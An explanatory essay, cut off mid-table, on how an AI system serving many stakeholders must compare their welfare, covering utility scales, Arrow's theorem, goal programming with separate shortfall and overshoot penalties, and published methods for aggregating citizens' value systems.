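# Comparing welfare between people when an AI system learns from many stakeholders

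## What it means to compare one person's welfare with another's

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a claim that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more from a change than someone else loses. People make such comparisons when they set taxes, ration medicine and go about ordinary family life, but economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether the comparisons have any factual basis. The disagreement now matters to the design of AI systems, because a single system often serves many people. Its designers may rely on value learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements so that the system can act on it. The system's stakeholders are the people whose preferences ought to count in what it does, and they seldom all want the same thing. But an optimiser needs one objective, which assigns a single number to each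 possible outcome. Somebody therefore has to combine the stakeholders' separate scores for an outcome into one, and a common method is to add them up.

An AI system might advise a town on whether to turn a vacant plot of land into a garden, a playground or a car park. Ana, who lives beside the plot, likes the garden most and the car park least. Ben, who drives in from a village, has the opposite ranking. Whatever the system recommends, it trades a loss to one of them against a gain to the other.

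### What a utility number records

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Suppose a designer writes down 10, 6 and 0 for Ana. Other numbers would have done as well:

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Tripled, plus 5 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 35 | 100 |
| Playground | 6 | 23 | 36 |
| Car park | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Upper gap divided by lower gap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.78 |

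Every column puts the garden first and the car park last. If the designer knows only Ana's ranking, the squared numbers describe her preferences as accurately as the original ones, and the sizes of the gaps mean nothing. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal.

Choices between gambles reveal more than a ranking does, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in the 1940s. Suppose Ana can have either the playground for certain or a lottery between the garden and the car park, and we vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the garden has a 60% chance, the playground's utility is 60% of the way up from the car park's to the garden's. The original numbers (10 for the garden, 6 for the playground and 0 for the car park) fit, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. Tripling them and adding 5 also fits, since 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 5 = 23. Squaring them doesn't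 fit, because the lottery would then be worth 60 and the playground 36, and Ana would prefer the lottery. As long as her choices between lotteries are consistent, they determine the ratios between differences in her utility, but not the size of the unit or the position of zero.

Neither gap in the information matters while Ana is the only stakeholder. Now add Ben, whose lottery choices fit the numbers 0, 5 and 8:

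| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Sum | Sum with Ben's numbers tripled | Sum with Ana's numbers tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **30** |
| Playground | 6 | 5 | **11** | 21 | 23 |
| Car park | 0 | 8 | 8 | **24** | 8 |

Rescaling one person's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, doesn't change any of that person's choices, including choices between lotteries. But each of the three outcomes has the highest total under one of the scalings, so the system's recommendation depends on a number that nobody could have learned by watching Ana and Ben separately. Multiplying a person's utility by a weight before adding has the same effect as rescaling. A designer persuaded by John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to use a weighted sum therefore still needs to find the weights.

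In *Preferences & Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Matt Kopec and Serena Wang, who taught a session on the problem to a Harvard computer science class in 2025, compared it with converting temperatures. One can put two thermometers in the same water and convert a reading of 68°F to 20°C, but two voters' utility functions differ in ways that allow no such simple conversion. Kopec and Wang also quoted a group of computer scientists who wrote in 2021 that the existence of comparable utilities "is rarely disputed", and an economist who wrote in 2022 that comparing them is "scientifically impossible".

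### Comparable units and comparable levels

The economist Amartya Sen mapped a range of intermediate positions between those in 1970 and revisited them in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999). He asks which changes to people's welfare numbers would lose no real information, then requires any rule for combining the numbers to give the same answer before and after such a change. The cases below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

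| What one can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate multiplier and a separate added constant for each person | Following one fixed person |
| Units | One multiplier for everyone, a separate added constant for each person | Adding up |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Helping the worst-off first |
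| Units and levels | One multiplier and one added constant for everyone | Either adding up or helping the worst-off first |

A unit comparison is about gains and losses, such as the claim that replacing the playground with the garden would help Ana less than it would hurt Ben. A level comparison is about how well off people are, such as the claim that Ben with the garden is worse off than Ana with the playground. Someone can accept one kind of claim and reject the other.

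Ranking options by total welfare requires only that people's units be comparable. Adding 20 to all of Ben's numbers raises every total by 20, so the playground still wins. The rule of helping the worst-off first, which economists call maximin, picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. On the original numbers, the lowest scores are 0 for the garden, 5 for the playground and 0 for the car park, so the playground wins under this rule too. But adding 20 to Ben's numbers makes Ana the worst-off person in every outcome, and the garden wins. If we add 20 to Ana's numbers instead, the car park wins. Squaring both people's numbers changes the totals to 100 for the garden, 61 for the playground and 64 for the car park, so the garden now has the highest total. The playground still wins under maximin because squaring preserves the order of all six scores.

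If designers can compare both units and levels of welfare, few rules remain. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) reports a 1978 theorem for groups of at least three people. It assumes that a rule treats everyone alike, favours any change that helps someone and harms nobody, ignores people whom a decision does not affect, and includes at least a minimal concern for equality. Any such rule must either prefer the larger total welfare whenever the totals differ, or help the worst-off person first and break ties by the welfare of the next-worst-off. A rule that gives more weight to a unit of welfare below zero than to a unit above it belongs to neither family, and it requires a zero point that means the same thing for everybody as well as a common unit.

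### Arrow's theorem

The entry "following one fixed person" in the table comes from a result by Kenneth Arrow. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), he started from a puzzle about voting. Three voters must choose among disarmament, cold war and hot war. One ranks them in that order, another prefers cold war to hot war to disarmament, and the last prefers hot war to disarmament to cold war. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. The majority's preferences form a circle, so there is no best option.

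Arrow asked whether another method could avoid this using only each person's ranking, with no comparison between people. He set four conditions. The method should produce a consistent collective ranking whatever rankings people have. If everybody prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives). And no single person's preferences should always prevail. Arrow proved that no method meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options.

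Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when a rule can use the richer data that lottery choices give about each person. Blackorby and Bossert explain why. When a rule ranks two outcomes under the independence condition, it can use only two numbers per person, one for each outcome. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order, so Ana's 10 and 6 could just as well be 1 and 0, or 1,000 and 0. The only information left is which number is higher, and that is the ranking Arrow started with.

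Arrow's impossibility result no longer holds when welfare can be compared between people. Adding up welfare satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions if units of welfare are comparable, and maximin does so if levels are comparable. Sen concluded that voting data are unsuitable for judging social welfare, because a ballot records what each person prefers but not who has more at stake.

Another way out is to give up independence. The Borda count, for instance, gives each voter's lowest-ranked option one point, the next-lowest two, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with fifteen voters and four options in which option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes his ranking but still places x above z, and x now wins by 52 to 51. Many theorists regard giving up independence as a way to avoid interpersonal comparison altogether. Baccelli (2022) disagrees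 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, arguing that relaxing independence already admits some interpersonal comparisons that the condition had ruled out. The Borda count supports this argument because it counts one step in Ana's ranking as much as one step in Ben's. This sets an exchange rate between them that changes with the other options on the list.

### Robbins's objection and partial comparisons

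It is hard to say what would make a comparison of two people's welfare true. Lionel Robbins raised this problem in 1932, in *Significance of Economic Science*, against a popular argument for redistribution. The argument was that an extra pound means less to a person the more pounds that person has, so it means less to a rich man than to a poor one, and moving it from one to the other raises total utility. Robbins accepted the premise about a single person but denied that it implies anything about two. If observers disagree over whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If they disagree over whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, they have no such test. A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction, and Robbins remarked that testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". He imagined a man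 who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, and thought that we could call this claim hateful but could not refute it.

Robbins did not want to end such comparisons, though people often read him that way. He observed that everyone makes them daily, and he was content for public finance to assume that people in similar circumstances have an equal capacity for satisfaction, as long as nobody presented the assumption as a scientific finding. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he even called the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". For the designer of an AI system, though, the implication is fairly large. If Robbins is right, somebody has to choose and defend the exchange rate between Ana's welfare and Ben's, because more data about their behaviour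 will not supply it.

Sen replied that it is hard to justify rejecting comparisons outright, even for states of mind. Few people would hesitate to say that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) gives a similar example, in which Zara and her family are healthy, comfortable and safe, while Juan and his are suffering in a concentration camp. Hardly anyone would deny that Zara is better off. Judgements like these are crude but can be informative, because comparability comes in degrees.

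The town's plot shows how a partial comparison works. Let *w* be the value of one of Ben's units in Ana's units. The totals are then 10 for the garden, 6 + 5*w* for the playground and 8*w* for the car park. The playground beats the garden if *w* is above 0.8 and beats the car park if *w* is below 2. Someone who is sure only that *w* lies between 1 and 1.5 can therefore recommend the playground without choosing an exact figure. If the plausible range is 0.5 to 1.5, the playground still beats the car park, but whether it beats the garden depends on *w*. Sen's formal proposal likewise ranks one option above another if it has the higher weighted sum under every admissible set of weights. A unanimity requirement could not rank any of these options, because Ana and Ben disagree about every pair.

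Pivato argues that crude comparisons suffice for many public questions, such as whether to fund disaster relief, but concedes that they may fail between people in roughly equal circumstances. Many of an AI system's decisions for its stakeholders involve people in such circumstances. Pivato adds that a comparison might be incomplete either because nobody knows the true answer or because there isn't one. If the answer exists but is unknown, more evidence could narrow the range of *w*, and the Oxford economist Kevin Roberts maintains that methods exist for estimating the missing information. If there is no answer, more evidence cannot narrow the range.

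Designers could instead compare something easier to observe. Measuring the strength of people's preferences by what they would pay would favour the rich, to whom a pound generally matters less. An index of quality of life could combine health, income and education, but somebody would have to decide how much health is worth how much education, and why one formula should fit people with very different aims. Pivato considers that problem about as difficult as the one it replaces. Kopec and Wang had groups of their students try a more direct method, ranking pairs of a person and a snack. The students asked, for example, whether Cade, a vegan, would be better off with a snack bar than Ash, who avoids carbohydrates, would be with cheese. Kopec and Wang hold that comparisons of utility are unproblematic if everyone in a group can imagine the others' positions and all agree on the ranking. It is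 not obvious how a system with a million users could meet those conditions, though a group of four classmates might.

### Choice, preference and welfare

Even with a shared scale, we would still need to know what the numbers on it measure. A choice is something a person does, such as clicking on one of two answers. A preference is the ranking the person holds. Welfare is how well the person's life goes. Value learning usually starts with choices or reports, and each step from those to welfare requires an assumption.

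Arrow stipulated that someone who picks x over y prefers x. But people sometimes pick an option they don't prefer, either by mistake, because they are in a hurry or have misread an option, or on purpose. In the Borda example, the voter who reordered his ranking may have preferred x to z all along and submitted a false ranking to get x.

The step from preference to welfare is harder. The economist A. C. Pigou complained in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951) that his colleagues used "utility" both for how much people desire a thing and for how much satisfaction they get from it. These differ when someone badly wants a thing that then disappoints them. Preferences can also concern matters well beyond a person's own life. In Arrow's example, a man may object to factory smoke on his land and also to the existence of heathenism in Central Africa. The form of these preferences does not show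 which of them is his business, so discounting either is a value judgement. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, lists further candidates for what a system might respect: the preferences people declare, those their behaviour reveals, those they would have if perfectly informed and rational, and those that remain after excluding sadism and the like. A designer who picks one of these takes an ethical position, even if the documentation does not state it.

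A system may learn larger numbers for Ana than for Ben because she stands to gain more, because she wants things more intensely, or because she chooses more consistently. Consistency alone is enough to produce larger numbers under methods that take the randomness in people's choices as their unit. Sen's worry concerns people whose numbers come out too small. Someone who has lived for years in poverty or under another person's control may come to terms with it, take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what seems out of reach. They are still deprived, but their desires no longer show it. For example, a housing system that learned from tenants' repair requests would tend to assign the least urgency to a tenant who had given up asking.

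## One shared setting for three people, with separate penalties for too little and too much

Suppose Ana and Ben share an AI assistant at work with a colleague, Chloe. The assistant has a single caution setting, from 0 to 10. At 0 it acts on every request immediately, and at 10 it asks for confirmation before almost every step. Ana wants the setting at 2, Ben wants 5 and Chloe wants 8.

These targets leave out how much each person minds missing them, and in which direction. Ana can live with an assistant that is a little too bold, but she hates interruptions. Ben and Chloe worry more about mistakes. A dissatisfaction function captures this with three numbers per person: a target *t*, a penalty rate *a* for each point of shortfall, and a penalty rate *b* for each point of overshoot. For person *i* and setting *x*:

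Dᵢ(x) = aᵢ · max(0, tᵢ − x) + bᵢ · max(0, x − tᵢ)

On a graph, each person's dissatisfaction forms a V with its tip at their target and one arm steeper than the other. Ana's dissatisfaction rises by 1 for each point of shortfall and by 3 for each point of overshoot. For Ben and Chloe, it rises by 2 for each point of shortfall and by 1 for each point of overshoot. At a setting of 5, Ana gets three points more caution than she wants, so her dissatisfaction is 9. Ben has none. Chloe gets three points less than she wants, so hers is 6.

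To choose a setting, the designer multiplies each person's dissatisfaction by a weight *w*, adds up the results and looks for the lowest total. With every weight equal to 1, the totals at the three targets are:

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | **15** |
| 8 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 21 |

No setting between the targets has a lower total penalty than 5. Each point of movement from 2 towards 5 adds 3 to Ana's penalty and takes 2 off both Ben's and Chloe's, so the total falls by 1. Each point from 5 towards 8 adds 3 to Ana's penalty and 1 to Ben's and takes 2 off Chloe's, so the total rises by 2. The slope of the total changes only at someone's target, so at least one target is always a best setting.

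### Goal programming

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, have added up penalties like these since the 1950s. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson (1955) developed a pay formula for executives at General Electric. Charnes and Cooper (1975) recalled in *Goal programming and constrained regression* that the formula had to fit the data and conform to the company's hierarchy and other policies. Least squares, the usual method, minimises the sum of squared errors and could not easily handle those restrictions, so the team minimised the sum of absolute errors instead.

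An absolute value has a kink in it, which standard linear methods cannot deal with directly. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, describe the way round this. One splits each miss into two variables, neither of which may go below zero. For the caution setting, let *n* be a person's shortfall and *p* the overshoot:

x + nᵢ − pᵢ = tᵢ

At a setting of 5, Ana's equation is 5 + 0 − 3 = 2 and Chloe's is 5 + 3 − 0 = 8. The designer then minimises the sum of wᵢ(aᵢnᵢ + bᵢpᵢ). A person's *n* and *p* are never both above zero in the best solution, because lowering both by the same amount would keep the equation true and reduce the penalty. The problem is now linear, so a computer can solve it quickly even with thousands of people and many settings. Charnes and Cooper named the method goal programming in a 1961 book. Their 1975 survey, *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*,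 gives the version with separate weights for deviations above and below a goal.

Most goal programmes serve one decision-maker with several goals. *A Multicriteria Macroeconomic Model with Intertemporal Equity and Spatial Spillovers* (Kunze, La Torre and Marsiglio, 2019) describes a planner who sets one target for what people get from consumption over the years and another for the capital left at the end, with two weights for each. If she dislikes the result, she can change the weights until the trade-off matches what she wants. Methods for choosing weights rely on one person's judgement of the trade-off, for instance by asking the decision-maker to compare the goals two at a time.

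Charnes and Cooper also mention that each goal could belong to a different player in a game. The mathematics stays the same, but there is no longer a single planner to compare the goals. Ana can say how many points of shortfall she would accept to avoid one point of overshoot, but she can't judge in the same way how Chloe's shortfall compares with her own overshoot.

Goal programmers have rules for putting unlike things on one scale, since it makes no sense to add kilos of potatoes to pints of beer. González-Pachón and Romero suggest dividing each deviation by its target, so that every miss becomes a percentage. They note that this fails when a target is zero. A worse problem when the goals belong to different people is that the best setting can depend on how the dial is labelled, even if nobody's wishes change. Dividing Ana's penalties by 2, Ben's by 5 and Chloe's by 8 makes the best setting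 2, which is Ana's target. If the dial is relabelled to measure boldness instead of caution, with 10 where 0 used to be, Ana's target becomes 8, Ben's stays at 5 and Chloe's becomes 2. The best setting is then Chloe's target, which is 8 on the old dial.

Another option is to rank the goals strictly, so that no gain on a lower-ranked goal can make up for any loss on a higher one. This "preemptive" method needs no exchange rate between people. But if Ana comes first, the setting goes to 2, and Ben and Chloe have no influence because Ana's preferences leave no tie to break. This again amounts to following one fixed person. Even with a single decision-maker, strict rankings tend to make the lower goals irrelevant. González-Pachón and Romero cite a check of more than twenty published applications, in which all but one had at least one priority level that made no difference to the answer.

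### What Ana's choices reveal

A designer who watches Ana choose between settings can learn her target and the ratio of her two penalty rates. Her target is 2, her favourite setting. Suppose she is also indifferent between 0.5, which is 1.5 points short, and 2.5, which is half a point over. Then 1.5*a* = 0.5*b*, so her overshoot rate *b* is three times her shortfall rate *a*. Rates of 1 and 3 fit her choices, but so do 2 and 6, or 100 and 300.

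Lotteries can test the shape of the function. If Ana finds a coin toss between settings of 2 and 3 exactly as good as 2.5 for certain, her dissatisfaction grows at a constant rate between those settings. But lotteries cannot determine the size of her rates, just as they could not determine the unit of her utility for the vacant plot.

The table below gives the totals for the original rates, with both of Chloe's rates tripled, and with both of Ana's doubled. Each person would make the same choices in all three cases. The last column gives the setting that minimizes the largest individual dissatisfaction.

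| Version | Total at 2 | Total at 5 | Total at 8 | Lowest total | Smallest maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 18 | 15 | 21 | **5** | 4.4 |
| Chloe's rates tripled | 42 | 27 | 21 | **8** | 6 |
| Ana's rates doubled | 18 | 24 | 39 | **2** | 3.5 |

Tripling Chloe's weight would have the same effect as tripling her rates, so "equal weights" is not a neutral starting point. A designer who gives everyone a weight of 1 has already decided how much each person counts, by whatever procedure set the sizes of the rates. For three people there are two such decisions to make, since only the ratios between their scales matter, and for a million people there are 999,999. (Some bargaining rules multiply people's gains instead of adding them, which makes the scales cancel.)

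Minimising the largest dissatisfaction doesn't remove the problem. Under the original rates, this rule picks 4.4, where Ana and Chloe are both at 7.2 and any change makes one of them worse off. Rescaling still moves the chosen setting, though less than it does under the total. Like maximin, this rule also depends on levels. If the assistant handles Chloe's first language badly, which adds 5 to her dissatisfaction at every setting, the rule picks 5.4 instead of 4.4, while the total still picks 5.

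González-Pachón and Romero describe a mixture of the two rules that weights the total by a number λ and the maximum by 1 − λ. They recommend it because using the total alone can serve one goal very badly, while using the maximum alone can give poor results overall. In the caution example, the mixture gives 4.4 for any λ below 0.75 and 5 for any λ above it. Designers can use λ to express a view about fairness, but somebody has to choose its value, and the mixture still depends on the unknown scales in both rules.

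A rough comparison may still be enough. If only the multiplier on Chloe's rates changes, 5 has the lowest total as long as that multiplier is between 0.5 and 2. If only Ana's changes, the range is one third to four thirds. So a designer who is confident that at most one person's original numbers are off, and by no more than about a quarter, need not worry much about this decision. But a designer who thinks Ana's discomfort might be double her original numbers has no basis for preferring 5 to 2.

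### Quantiles, means and exaggerated targets

The problem becomes much simpler if everyone has the same two penalty rates. Let *F* be the share of people whose targets lie at or below the current setting, and raise the setting slightly. For those people the setting moves further past what they want, at a cost of *b* each. For everyone else it moves closer, which saves *a* each. Raising it lowers the total as long as

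(1 − F) · a > F · b, or F < a / (a + b)

The designer should therefore keep raising the setting until the share of people with targets at or below it reaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). This point is called the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile of the targets. If too little and too much are equally bad, the fraction is one half and the best setting is the median. If a point of shortfall is four times as bad as a point of overshoot, the fraction is 0.8, and at most a fifth of the people have targets above the setting. For the three targets of 2, 5 and 8, the best setting is 5 when the common rates for shortfall and overshoot are 1 and 1, 8 when they are 3 and 1, and 2 when they are 1 and 3.

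This rule relies on a comparison between people, because it assumes that everyone has the same rates and therefore that a point of shortfall is exactly as bad for Ana as for Chloe. The comparison may be easy to miss, since the rule depends only on the ratio of the rates, which one person's choices can reveal. If Chloe's rates were both twice Ana's, their ratios would still be the same, but the best setting would be a quantile of a list in which Chloe appeared twice.

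If each person's dissatisfaction is instead the square of the setting's distance from their target, the total is lowest at the mean of the targets. A linear penalty pulls the setting towards a person's target with the same force at any distance, while a squared penalty pulls harder the further away the setting is, and these pulls balance at the mean. For targets of 2, 5 and 8, the mean and the median are both 5, but they can easily differ for other targets.

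The mean and the median can differ, for example, when somebody exaggerates. Suppose the designer asks people for their targets, and Chloe reports 10 instead of 8 to try to get more caution. The median of 2, 5 and 10 is still 5, but the mean rises to about 5.7. The dial's maximum limits how far she can move the mean. With an open-ended quantity such as a budget, she could report 80 and raise the mean to 29, while the median would still be 5.

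Under a linear penalty, it makes no difference how far Chloe's reported target is above the outcome. She can change the result only by reporting a target below it, which works against her. If she reports 3, the median drops to 3. The same reasoning applies to any other quantile and to the original example with its unequal rates. The disadvantage is that the median also ignores honest extremes. If Chloe really needed a setting of 10, she would get no more than she gets now.

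This resistance to exaggeration applies only to targets. If Chloe can also report her own penalty rates, she can report 6 and 3 instead of 2 and 1, and the shared setting will be the 8 she wanted. Unequal rates are the reason for using dissatisfaction functions, since they let Ana register that interruptions bother her a lot. But letting people report their own rates also gives everyone a reason to overstate how much things bother them.

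Squaring the distances doesn't solve the problem of scale either. If we keep the original rates, Ana's penalty for an overshoot of three points becomes 3 × 9 = 27, and the best setting is about 4.6. Tripling Chloe's rates raises it to 5.9, while doubling Ana's instead lowers it to 3.8. The best setting now moves gradually rather than jumping from one person's target to another's, which may make it easier to overlook how much it depends on the scales.

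### Combining the values of citizens and countries

Researchers have used this family of penalties to work out which values an AI system should follow when people disagree. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the "consensus" that lies closest to everyone's individual position. If each person's position is a single number *t*, their method finds the *x* that minimises

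(Σ wᵢ · |tᵢ − x|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When a position consists of several numbers, the sum runs over all of them. The penalty is symmetric, so being above one's position is as bad as being below it. The designer chooses the exponent *p*. At *p* = 1 the method minimises total distance, and the result for a single number is the median, or a weighted median if the weights differ. At *p* = 2 the result is the weighted mean. As *p* grows, the largest distance makes up more of the sum, and in the limit, *p* = ∞, only the largest distance counts. The result is then the midpoint between the two most extreme positions, and the weights have no effect. Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian.

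Their first dataset comes from Súdwest-Fryslân, a municipality in the Netherlands. In 2020 it asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and to explain their choices. From the answers of 795 residents, researchers estimated how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. The consensus positions, where 1 is the top of the ranking and 5 the bottom, came out as follows:

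| Exponent | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| *p* = 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| *p* = 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| *p* = ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In the worst-case version, all five values tie for third place. For each value, at least one of the 795 residents ranked it first and at least one ranked it last, and third is the midpoint. The tie is therefore not evidence of the residents' shared priorities. The greatest distance between any resident's ranking of a value and the consensus fell from 3 places to 2, but the average distance rose by up to 8%, and the tied ranking gives the municipality no guidance.

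Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the residents' views about which values are relevant to which policies, coded as 1 for relevant and 0 for not. The highest share of residents who considered a value relevant to a policy was 45.2%, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes charge. Because no share exceeds half, the consensus at *p* = 1 is zero everywhere, as if no value mattered to any policy. At *p* = ∞ it is 0.5 everywhere. Only the intermediate exponents preserve the pattern in the answers, and at *p* = 2 the consensus equals the percentage of residents who considered the value relevant.

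The second dataset covers 34 countries in the European Values Study, a large survey. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) had already used this dataset in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, which introduced the method. They measured each country's degree of preference for "religiosity" over "permissiveness" by the share of its people who consider religion important. A share above 0.5 means that religiosity ranks above permissiveness in that country.

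| Exponent | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| *p* = 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| *p* = 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| *p* = ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

With population weights, the consensus switches from permissiveness to religiosity between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. The consensus judgement of same-sex parenthood among non-religious citizens, on a scale from −1 to 1, falls from 0.187 at *p* = 1 to −0.077 at *p* = ∞. A system that followed these consensuses would take different sides on contested questions depending on the exponent *p*.

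Readers can check some of these figures against the countries' own numbers. The 0.580 is the midpoint between Georgia, at 0.94, and the Czech Republic, at 0.22, and the other 32 countries don't affect it. The 0.504 is one of many equally good answers. With 34 equally weighted countries, the middle two are Lithuania, at 0.48, and Russia, at 0.51, and every number between them gives the same total distance. Some of those numbers put permissiveness first, so the reported preference for religiosity at *p* = 1 depends on which one the software returned.

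The worst-case rule can leave the consensus even less determined. When it covers several judgements at once, only the widest disagreement counts, and in this dataset that is the one over same-sex parenthood. The consensus on divorce among non-religious citizens can then lie anywhere from about −0.02 to 0.32 without changing the largest distance. The 2022 paper gives it as 0.234 and the 2024 paper as 0.159, and both are correct solutions.

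The labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" also need care. For any finite exponent, minimising the distance gives the same answer as minimising the plain sum of wᵢ · |tᵢ − x|ᵖ. So *p* = 2 is also utilitarian for people whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of their distance from x. The exponent therefore mixes how quickly a person's dissatisfaction grows, a fact about that person, with how much priority the worst-off should get, a question of fairness. Residents in the Dutch survey weren't asked whether a second place of displacement bothers them more than the first.

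Like the Borda count, the method assumes an exchange rate between people by treating a place in one resident's ranking as equal to a place in another's. The weights could adjust for differences in intensity, but Lera-Leri and colleagues use them for social influence, giving each resident a weight of 1 and each country either 1 or its share of the population. Treating places as equal may well be the best available choice, but it is the same assumption as common penalty rates in the caution example.

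Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of the exponent *p* to decision-makers and advise them to plot how the consensus changes with it. They found that the value of *p* above which the consensus is closer to the egalitarian answer than to the utilitarian one depends on the data. It was around 3 for the Dutch residents and between 2 and 3 for the European countries. An official who always used *p* = 2.5 could therefore get a result closer to the utilitarian answer in one consultation and to the egalitarian answer in another.

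### Several agreements instead of one

When people's positions are far apart, a consensus may represent nobody. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, therefore let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person has a value system and a tolerance, which is how far an agreement may be from that value system. The program first links people whose positions are close enough for both of them. In each round, everyone's position moves partway towards the positions of the people they are linked to, but is also pulled back towards where it started. Links break when two people's positions move too far apart, and new ones form when positions come close enough. Each group that is still connected at the end shares an agreement.

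Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on value systems from the same Dutch consultation, this time with 876 participants. They set the tolerances themselves, based on the distances between pairs of participants. A tolerance at the lower quartile of those distances produced 45 groups, many with only one member. The median produced 8 groups, the upper quartile 3 and the maximum 1. Of the 8 groups, one ranked becoming a major energy supplier first among the policies and another ranked it last, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden. At the median tolerance, the European countries split into a mostly western group and a mostly eastern one that also included Italy and Portugal.

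The participants' utilities were substantially higher than under a single consensus. Part of that improvement is arithmetic, because the best agreement for a group can't give its members a lower total than an agreement chosen for everybody, and people in groups of one keep their own views. 8 groups did nearly as well as 45, which is more informative because it suggests that the residents' views cluster.

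The penalties in this method also contain a comparison between people. The program divides each miss by 1 minus the person's weight on that value, then squares the result, so penalties grow faster for values the person considers important. In one of the paper's examples, two friends give a car the same safety score, but one puts a weight of 0.6 on safety and the other 0.3. A one-point miss on that score produces a penalty of 6.25 for the first friend and about 2 for the second, which gives the first about three times the influence. That seems reasonable for safety alone, but everyone's weights add up to 1, and people who concentrate theirs get larger total penalties. If the setting misses by one point on all three values, someone with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has about four times the total penalty of someone who weights them equally. Single-minded people therefore have more influence within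 a group, whether or not they care more.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of groups to systems that learn how to act over many steps. People compare pairs of behaviours, and the algorithm learns one shared measure of how well a behaviour fits each value. It also sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights on the values and its own policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). A cluster represents a member well if its weights give the same ranking as the member for most pairs of behaviours. Every pair counts equally, so a disagreement that matters a lot to someone counts no more than one that hardly matters to them.

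How much grouping helps depends on whether the groups can have different outcomes. If the assistant could switch settings according to who is using it, Ana could have 2 and Chloe 8, and nobody would need to compare their welfare. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues similarly suggest that the municipality might propose different energy policies in different areas. But a decision on whether to build one large wind farm affects all the groups. Comparisons are also still needed within any group that has more than one member. For example, if Ben and Chloe share a setting without Ana, the lowest total penalty is at 8 under their original rates and at 5 if we triple Ben's.

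### Bands, thresholds and targets that move

So far everyone's dissatisfaction has had the same basic shape, which may be wrong. González-Pachón and Romero point out that standard goal programming makes the very strong assumptions that the target is exact and that the penalty grows by the same amount with every step away from it.

Many people are happy with a range of settings. Ben, for example, may not notice any difference between 4 and 6. The usual remedy is to set the penalty to zero within that range and let it rise on either side. In the caution example, this moves the best setting from 5 to 4, with a total penalty of 14, because a small move towards Ana's preference no longer adds to Ben's penalty. A designer who asks each person for only one number would not learn that Ben is equally happy with 4.

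Charnes and Cooper describe a programme they worked on for the US Coast Guard, which had to decide what percentage of oil transfers between ships and shore to monitor. The goal was anywhere from 20% to 40%. The penalty outside that band had several straight segments with different slopes, based partly on how monitoring seemed to affect spills and partly on the managers' judgement. Charnes and Cooper warn that such slopes can change the priorities between goals, whatever the official weights, and that the slopes and weights have to be set together. In an AI system with many stakeholders, a designer could therefore shift influence from one person to another by changing the penalty slopes, even if the official weights stayed the same.

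Another problem is that people may name a target that is merely good enough. Goal programming is closely connected to the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means looking for a satisfactory option instead of the best one. Suppose everyone says that an answer within ten seconds is acceptable, and the designer penalises only longer waits. Answers in nine seconds and in one second then both score zero, even if everyone prefers the faster one. Kunze and colleagues note that goal programmes can produce results like this, where somebody could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, and that a second step can detect and correct them. The correction works only if the designer knows that people would like more than they asked for. The tenant who had given up on repairs would be easy to satisfy under this method.

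Thresholds cause more trouble than bands. Suppose Chloe handles medical records and may not use the assistant at all if the caution setting is below 6. Every setting under 6 is then equally useless to her. Let her dissatisfaction be 12 for all of them and follow the original formula from 6 upwards:

| Setting | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
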